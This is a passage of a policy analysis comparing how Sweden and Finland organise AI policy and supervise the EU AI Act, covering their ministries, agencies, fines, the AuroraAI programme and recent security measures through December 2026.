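Computing power received more attention as the year went on. On 30 July the government tasked the Tax Agency with making European AI gigafactories possible, partly to strengthen Sweden's independence (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige och EU tar första steg mot AI-gigafabriker*, 2026). In October it authorised the agency to join the procurement agreement with EuroHPC, the EU's body for supercomputing (Regeringskansliet, *Nästa steg i satsningen på europeiska AI-gigafabriker*, 2026). Although a tax authority is an unusual buyer of supercomputers, the agency runs large computer systems of its own and already shared responsibility for the AI workshop.

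### The AI Act and a new agency

Swedish governments normally appoint an inquiry before they draft a bill, then send its report to agencies and organisations for comment. This process produces careful laws but takes time. The inquiry on the AI Act delivered its report, SOU 2025:101, to Slottner on 6 October 2025, two months after the EU's deadline for naming authorities.

The inquiry proposed a supplementary law. It also proposed that PTS, the Swedish Post and Telecom Authority, lead market surveillance and be the single point of contact, while specialised authorities supervise AI in their own fields. PTS was a natural choice because it already coordinates Swedish supervision of online platforms under the Digital Services Act and, unlike most Swedish agencies, knows how to regulate large technology companies.

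The comment period lasted until 23 February 2026, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden’s AI Strategy*. The strategy had come out three days earlier. It is unclear whether parliament has since passed a law, so the inquiry's division of tasks may not be in force in December 2026. Without such a law, the AI Act's bans still apply to companies in Sweden, but an authority would lack a secure legal basis for fining anyone who breaks them.

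The uncertainty matters little for the rejected warehouse worker, since the high-risk duties for hiring systems don't apply yet. For now, the worker can turn to two Swedish authorities: IMY about the use of personal data, and the Equality Ombudsman about discrimination.

PTS will merge with Digg on 1 January 2027 to form Digitaliseringsmyndigheten, the Digitisation Authority, according to Telecompaper's *Sweden's new Digitisation Authority gets logo* (2026). The new agency would presumably take over any AI Act tasks that PTS has. It would then supervise AI while continuing Digg's work of getting public bodies to use more digital technology.

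Bech-Nielsen's question in the Danish parliament, about giving supervision to an agency that promotes digital government, therefore applies in Sweden too. The ban on ministerial rule does not prevent an agency's own managers from being lenient with a municipality that they have spent years encouraging to adopt AI. Separate departments for advice and supervision would help, as would leaving supervision of the public sector's more sensitive systems to another authority, such as IMY.

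### The government of 4 December 2026

Slottner's post disappeared when a new government was formed after the election of 13 September. The four opposition parties had won three more seats than the parties supporting Kristersson, but they could not agree on a government in more than two months of talks. One of them, the Centre Party, then changed sides. Its leader, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, became business minister and deputy prime minister in a four-party coalition with 136 of the 349 seats, as Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026) reported.

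Thand Ringqvist headed Företagarna, a federation of small companies, before entering politics. The minister leads a party that the coalition needs, and so has more bargaining power than Slottner had. But unlike Slottner, Thand Ringqvist does not sit in the ministry that writes the budget.

None of the 24 ministers in Land's *Här är alla ministrar i nya regeringen 2026* (2026) has digital policy or public administration in their title. The Finance Ministry now has two ministers instead of three. Elisabeth Svantesson stays as finance minister, and Niklas Wykman, who is responsible for financial markets, has also taken on state-owned companies. In his heading, Cavling reported that AI was moving to the business ministry, but the special responsibility he described covered only AI and space.

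It is therefore still unclear who has taken over the rest of digital policy, including responsibility for Digg and PTS. Both agencies belonged to the Finance Ministry under Slottner. Any transfer would have to appear in an annex to the ordinance on the Government Offices, which lists the subjects and agencies each ministry handles. If the agencies stay where they are, Thand Ringqvist will lead AI policy while the Finance Ministry prepares the budget and instructions of the agency likely to enforce the AI Act. That could work, since the government decides on instructions collectively, but officials in the two ministries would first have to agree on each draft.

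Funding is also uncertain. The AI package in the 2026 budget rested on an agreement between the previous government and the Sweden Democrats, who are not part of the new coalition. Cavling expects that ministers will have to persuade the Sweden Democrats, with whom the Centre Party has a difficult relationship, to accept their amending budget.

### How Swedish leaders have spoken about risk

In June 2025, before a summit of EU leaders, Prime Minister Kristersson made his best-known statement on AI policy, calling for a pause in parts of the AI Act. He described the rules as confusing because they were due to apply before common technical standards existed. His argument about timing was strong, and the EU accepted it a year later in the digital omnibus. Sweden was less well placed to apply the same argument to the naming of authorities under the act, since its government was about to miss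 its own deadline for doing so.

The government later claimed some of the credit in the foreword to Regeringskansliet's *Sveriges AI-strategi*, where Kristersson and Slottner wrote that the EU had taken note of Swedish proposals, particularly in the simplification package of autumn 2025. Denmark could make a similar claim about its own proposals.

In August 2025 Kristersson told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat for a second opinion. The prime minister's spokesperson said no sensitive information went into them. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied in Dagens Nyheter that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. The episode did little damage to Kristersson, but the strategy's goals do not answer the question it raised about how far people in power should rely on systems whose makers they do not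 control.

The strategy aims to get the most out of AI while managing the risks. Its foreword says that national security and individual rights and obligations apply online as well as offline. Kristersson and Slottner also acknowledged that many people feel unsure about when to use AI, and that not knowing how it works can make people worry about leaving too much responsibility to it. That explains the worry in some people, but many researchers who build the systems share it, and more education will not make it go away. Slottner's other comments on the subject were mostly about balance. HiQ's account of the conversation lists ethics, legislation and data protection as the difficult questions, and describes the trade-off between sharing data for innovation and protecting it from intrusion.

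On 9 July 2026 the government ordered the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency FRA, to coordinate and strengthen Sweden's cybersecurity work relating to new AI models, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen agerar för att stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026). On 2 September the government announced that it also intended to have FRA and the armed forces develop an AI-supported capability for cyber defence, according to Regeringskansliet's *Sveriges cybersäkerhet ska stärkas med AI* (2026).

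The July order is probably the clearest case of a Swedish government acting because of what the newest models can do, rather than how Swedes use them. It went to an agency under the Ministry of Defence, which was outside Slottner's area of responsibility and is now outside Thand Ringqvist's. The order covers only cybersecurity. It does not assign anyone to assess whether advanced models could escape human control, or to follow what their developers report about that risk.

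Thand Ringqvist has so far mainly stressed how important AI is. At the press conference on 4 December, the new minister told Cavling that AI was the government's most important issue, in the same way as cutting emissions. Sweden has a climate act that obliges the government to report to parliament every year and an independent council that checks whether its policies are enough to meet the national targets, but it has no equivalent act or council for AI. Xinhua's account of the agenda that Kristersson presented to parliament the same day includes growth, security, crime, climate and energy, but not AI.

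## Finland: several ministries and many supervisors

No Finnish minister has an assignment like the one Thand Ringqvist received in December 2026. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment has run the national AI programmes and drafts the laws that supplement the AI Act. The Ministry of Finance is responsible for AI in public administration, and the Ministry of Transport and Communications for data policy and networks.

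In practice their work overlaps. The economic ministry leads the government's working group on the AI Act, but a Finance Ministry official briefs the group on the EU's AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. The group's minutes, Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 30. kokous* (2025), show that the justice, health, education and interior ministries also take part. Traficom, which coordinates enforcement, belongs to the transport ministry.

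| Government | Economic affairs | Public administration (Ministry of Finance) | Transport and communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juha Sipilä, to June 2019 | Mika Lintilä | Anu Vehviläinen | Anne Berner |
| Antti Rinne, June to December 2019 | Katri Kulmuni | Sirpa Paatero | Sanna Marin |
| Sanna Marin, December 2019 to June 2023 | Mika Lintilä | Sirpa Paatero | Timo Harakka |
| Petteri Orpo, from June 2023 | Vilhelm Junnila; Wille Rydman from July 2023; Sakari Puisto from 2025 | Anna-Kaisa Ikonen | Lulu Ranne |

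The ministers in the third column hold a second ministerial post in the finance ministry, separate from the finance minister's, and their titles refer mainly to local government. Puisto, Ikonen and Ranne were in office at the end of 2025. Orpo's coalition has governed since then, but it is less certain that all three kept their posts through 2026.

Marin's government set up a ministerial working group in 2021 to coordinate digitalisation, the data economy and public administration. Decisions about money can go through a more powerful body, the Ministerial Committee on Economic Policy, which the prime minister chairs. In a debate in the Finnish parliament on 14 May 2025, the Social Democrat Miapetra Kumpula-Natri complained that this committee had ruled out extra funding for administrative tasks arising from EU law (Riksdagen, *Punkt i protokollet PR 50/2025 rd*, 2025). If she described the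 policy correctly, it constrained AI supervision more than any single minister's decision.

### The AI programmes of 2017 and 2020

Lintilä started Finland's first AI programme in May 2017, before Denmark or Sweden had anything similar. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired its steering group and later the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI.

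The steering group published a first report in late 2017, a second on work and ethics in 2018, and a final report in June 2019. The final report had eleven key actions. Eight came from the 2017 report and were mostly about competitiveness, data, expertise and better public services. The three added later dealt with changes to working life, a human-centred direction for AI, and security. The group therefore brought risk into the programme after settling its main aims, though earlier than many national strategies did.

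The best-known Finnish AI project of those years, *Elements of AI*, came from the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor rather than a ministry. They launched it in 2018 as a free online course for people without a technical background. The government adopted the course as a kind of national gift and promised, at the end of Finland's EU presidency in 2019, to have it translated into the EU's official languages.

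Lintilä returned to the economic ministry in December 2019 and launched a second programme, Artificial Intelligence 4.0, in November 2020. Jussi Herlin, of the lift manufacturer KONE, chaired it. This narrower programme was meant to help industry, especially small and medium-sized companies, adopt AI and other digital technology while cutting emissions. In its final report of December 2022, the steering group wanted Finnish industry to be clean, efficient and digital by 2030.

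Neither programme produced a lasting authority with general responsibility for AI. The economic ministry's most visible work on AI has since concerned the AI Act.

### AuroraAI

Finland's most ambitious attempt to use AI in government was AuroraAI, a programme to build a network that would match people with public services based on their life situation. The Ministry of Finance ran it from February 2020 to the end of 2022, after a preliminary study in 2018 and 2019. The Digital and Population Data Services Agency, which also keeps the population register, built the technical parts.

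The planners organised services around "life events" instead of agencies. Their early examples were moving to a new town to study, staying employable through further training, and looking after a family when the parents separate.

A 19-year-old admitted to a university at the other end of the country must normally find out which bodies handle the change of address, student aid, a room, health care and a bus pass. With AuroraAI, the student would describe the situation once, perhaps to a chatbot on a municipal website. The website would turn the answers into a few characteristics, such as age, municipality and need for housing, and send these over the network. A recommendation program would compare them with the national catalogue of services and return a short list of services, which companies and charities as well as authorities could provide. The student would then choose from the list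 and apply in the usual way, and the program would not decide whether the student got a benefit it had recommended.

Supporters of the larger vision imagined that a person could have a "digital twin", a set of data about their life that would let services anticipate their needs. This created the main legal difficulty, because Finnish authorities need a basis in statute to process personal data, and much of the twin's data, such as information about health or family problems, would be sensitive. Consent is a weak substitute for that basis, because people who depend on an authority can't always refuse freely.

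There was also an ethical objection that better data protection would not have removed. A system that predicts that a couple is about to separate may offer useful help, but the state also learns something the couple has told nobody. An authority that chooses which services people see first can also steer them, for example towards cheaper services.

The agency built something much closer to the modest version. Its recommendation software worked with Zekki, a website where young people rate ten areas of their lives and get suggestions for support. This is useful, but essentially a good search tool. By the time the programme ended, the network had not become an ordinary way to reach public services.

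Finland regulates automated decisions separately, in its general administrative law. Since May 2023 this law has allowed authorities to automate decisions that follow rules written in advance by people, but it does not allow a machine-learning system to make such decisions on its own. In the 2025 debate, Kumpula-Natri wanted the government to start examining how the constitution might allow AI in public decision-making. Rydman, then economic affairs minister, replied only that measures to bring AI into the state administration were under way.

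### Eight authorities, or fifteen

Finland missed the EU's deadline for naming its authorities by five months. The government sent its bill to parliament on 8 May 2025, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Government submits to Parliament legislation to implement the first phase* (2025). The economic affairs committee's (Talousvaliokunta) report, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle EU:n tekoälyasetusta täydentäväksi lainsäädännöksi* (2025), states that this was too late for the spring session's urgent business. President Alexander Stubb and Puisto signed the act on 22 December, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 along with changes to several other laws.

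The number of supervisors depends on what one counts. The act itself, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta* (2025), names eight market surveillance authorities.

| Authority | Main AI tasks |
|---|---|
| Data Protection Ombudsman | All prohibited practices; high-risk AI in biometrics, education, hiring, policing, migration, courts and elections; most credit scoring outside finance |
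| Traficom | Transparency duties; road traffic and critical digital infrastructure; radio equipment and pleasure boats |
| Finnish Supervisory Agency | Public benefits and services; emergency calls; products under workplace safety rules |
| Financial Supervisory Authority | Life and health insurance; credit scoring by the financial firms it supervises |
| Finnish Safety and Chemicals Agency (Tukes) | Lifts, pressure equipment and many consumer products; water supply |
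| Finnish Medicines Agency (Fimea) | Medical devices |
| Energy Authority | Electricity, heating and gas networks |
| Customs | Some toys |

The law firm guide Hannes Snellman's *AI Act* lists eight more bodies that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, such as the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, the Consumer Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice. The Data Protection Ombudsman is on both lists, so together they name 15 different bodies, the same number as in MLex's *New powers for Finnish data watchdog as EU’s AI Act takes effect* (2026). The count could also be 14, because the occupational safety authority on the second list now operates within the Finnish Supervisory Agency.

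The act also names four notifying authorities. Two of them, Traficom and Fimea, are supervisors as well. The other two are the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment and the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, so some Finnish ministries have a direct part in enforcement.

The Finnish division is fairly convenient for the rejected warehouse worker, because the Data Protection Ombudsman already handles complaints about personal data and will also supervise hiring systems once the high-risk rules apply. The board that sets fines can penalise an employer for failing to tell its own staff about a high-risk system before using it on them. But the Finnish list of punishable offences does not include breaches of the AI Act's separate duty to tell people, including job applicants, when such a system helps make decisions about them.

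### Traficom

As the single point of contact, Traficom also coordinates the other supervisors and gives them technical advice, but it cannot give them orders. Since 2 August 2026 it has been the main supervisor of the AI Act's transparency duties, the part of the law ordinary people are most likely to notice.

Traficom's *More transparency now required when AI is used* (2026) explains what the agency checks. A chatbot must be identifiable as one, unless this is obvious. A company or organisation that publishes a deepfake must disclose it clearly when people first see it. The same applies to AI-generated text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. However, the Finnish penalty does not apply to such text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

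Suppose a company posts a realistic video in which a mayor appears to recommend its product. Traficom advises a viewer to look for a label, consider whether the video could pass as authentic, ask the producer how it was made if necessary, and then report it. If an individual made the same video for private fun, the duty to disclose would not apply. Traficom can pursue the advertiser but often not the video tool's maker, because the Commission supervises companies that built both a tool and its underlying model.

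Since 1 June 2026 the AI Act authorities have also been responsible for high-risk AI systems under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products (Traficom, *New national act on cyber resilience enters into force on 1 June*, 2026).

### One board for every fine

A supervisor can order a company to correct a system, but it cannot fine the company for breaking the AI Act. It has to propose the fine to a sanctions board attached to Traficom. Traficom chairs the board, which consists of nine officials. Three come from the Finnish Supervisory Agency and one from each of the other authorities, including Traficom and the Data Protection Ombudsman but not Customs. The board can raise, lower or reject the proposed fine. If the vote is tied, the milder outcome applies.

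The government had wanted the board to decide only large fines. The draft of October 2024 would have let supervisors impose fines of less than 300,000 euros themselves, and the bill of May 2025 lowered the limit to 100,000. Parliament's constitutional law committee objected that several authorities might punish similar breaches differently, and that a single official could decide a fine of almost 100,000 euros. It also found the rules unusually hard to understand. The economic affairs committee then made the board responsible for all fines.

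This was probably the right change. The same credit-scoring program can fall under the Financial Supervisory Authority when a bank uses it and under the Data Protection Ombudsman when a shop does. With one board, both users at least face the same standard. However, the procedure is slower for small breaches, and the committee left open whether to revise it after some experience.

The board cannot fine public bodies. The exemption covers the state, municipalities, the wellbeing services counties that run health care, and the Lutheran and Orthodox churches. These bodies use many of the most sensitive systems, such as those that assess people for benefits. A supervisor can still order an authority to correct a system, but the authority does not risk a fine for having used it.

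Another gap in Finnish law is that the board has no clear basis for punishing breaches of the new EU ban on tools that make sexual images without consent. The Data Protection Ombudsman supervises all the AI Act's prohibited practices, including this one, but the section on fines lists only the seven older bans that the Danish act also covers. The working group noted in December 2025 that the omnibus would require changes to the Finnish rules on penalties. Until parliament makes those changes, the Ombudsman can still prohibit such a tool and threaten a fine for disobeying the order.

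### The case for data protection authorities

Finland could have given the leading role to the Data Protection Ombudsman. On 16 July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national data protection authorities cooperate, adopted a statement on their role, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*. The board argued that the authorities "already have experience and expertise" with AI's effects on fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities*. It also wanted them to be the single points of contact.

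There are good reasons for this view. Most AI systems that judge people use personal data, so a data protection authority will often be investigating them anyway. EU law also protects the authority's independence more firmly than that of an agency like Traficom, which works under a ministry with an interest in promoting digital services.

The Finnish government had more practical reasons for its choice. Rydman told parliament that Finland already divided product supervision among several authorities, and that AI supervision followed the same pattern. An inspector who knows lifts or medical devices can judge whether an AI component makes them dangerous, which a privacy lawyer cannot. Hannes Snellman's *Draft Government Proposal on the Implementation of EU’s AI Act Published* (2024) called Traficom the natural choice for the contact point because it already had that role under the Digital Services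 Act and the EU's network security rules.

The Ombudsman got most of what the European board had asked for, but not the coordinating role. The office supervises all the bans and most of the high-risk uses that affect people's rights. It also certifies biometric systems for the police and immigration authorities and then supervises them, an awkward combination that the AI Act requires.

Critics of the split model told the economic affairs committee that it was expensive and administratively burdensome. Supporters argued that it spread the workload and used existing expertise. The committee sided with the supporters but stressed that the authorities had to cooperate and share information.

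Lack of money is a more serious weakness. Jaana Strandman, a member of parliament for the Finns Party, cited the authorities' estimate that they would need about two million euros to set up supervision and about five million a year once it was fully running. The government gave them nothing extra and told them to move resources from other tasks. The future supervisors told the committee that additional money was essential, and Rydman conceded in the debate that later phases might require it. Eight authorities that each need a few AI specialists will struggle to recruit them from existing budgets, whereas a single authority would at least have had one team.

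### The second bill

The act of January 2026 was the first phase. A second bill is to set up the regulatory sandbox and cover how the police get permission to identify people biometrically from recordings. The ministry circulated a draft in spring 2025, with the laws due to take effect in February 2026. By September 2025, slides by the ministry official Laitinen (2025) gave spring 2026 as the date for the bill. In February 2026 the ministry postponed it to late August, and on 16 October Hannes Snellman still listed it as expected that month. It is unclear whether parliament has received it since.

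Part of the delay arose because the ministry was waiting for the Commission's detailed rules on sandboxes. The rest came from splitting supervision among several authorities. In June 2025 the working group discussed critics' objection that Traficom's decisions about the sandbox could not bind another supervisor (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 26. kokous*, 2025). Officials also had to decide whose advice would protect a company from a later fine.

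Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 31. kokous* (2026) put Traficom in overall charge. A sector's supervisor could suspend a test, but only Traficom could end it permanently. The bodies that protect fundamental rights were harder to include because no Finnish law specified which bodies these were. The autonomous province of Åland was preparing a separate AI supervision act.

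The omnibus has given Finland until August 2027 to open a sandbox, but the country holds a parliamentary election in April 2027. Bills that parliament has not finished by then lapse, so a new government would have to start again with only a few months left.

### Competition first, then security

Finnish ministers have worried more about Europe falling behind in AI than about the technology itself. Orpo's government programme calls for EU rules that are "enabling" and favourable to Finland, with as little additional national regulation as possible. Rydman gave the fullest ministerial account in the May 2025 debate, describing AI as one of the main fronts in geopolitical competition. Rydman said that China develops AI with little regard for ethical rules and that the United States regulates only once problems appear, and feared that the EU might regulate itself out of the field. But Rydman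 also defended supervision as a way to ensure that AI systems are safe and respect fundamental rights.

Merja Rasinkangas, a backbencher from Rydman's party, was more uneasy. She told parliament that nobody knew what AI's rapid rise would do to people, society and the world, and that wise regulation was needed to keep it under control. Rydman's closing reply dealt with competition, funding and copyright.

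The emphasis moved towards security in 2026. In September Finland announced an expert group on what AI means for foreign policy, national security and Europe's competitiveness, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland sets up expert group to assess AI security risks* (2026). The group was due to give Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen its recommendations by the end of November. On 4 December The New Finland's *AI-driven data breaches detected in Finland* (2026) reported Traficom's warning that autonomous tools speed up cyberattacks and leave defenders less time to respond.

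No Finnish minister is known to have addressed the possibility that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Finland's most relevant commitment came on 9 November 2026, when it joined other governments and leading AI companies in a declaration in Paris. They pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, citing Agence France-Presse). President Stubb took part by video.

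It is not clear who in Finland would test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The supervision act does not give this task to any of the eight authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office is solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Traficom has the cybersecurity expertise, the economic ministry is responsible for the AI Act, and the foreign ministry has the expert group. President Stubb leads foreign policy together with the government, but he cannot assign the job to any of these bodies.
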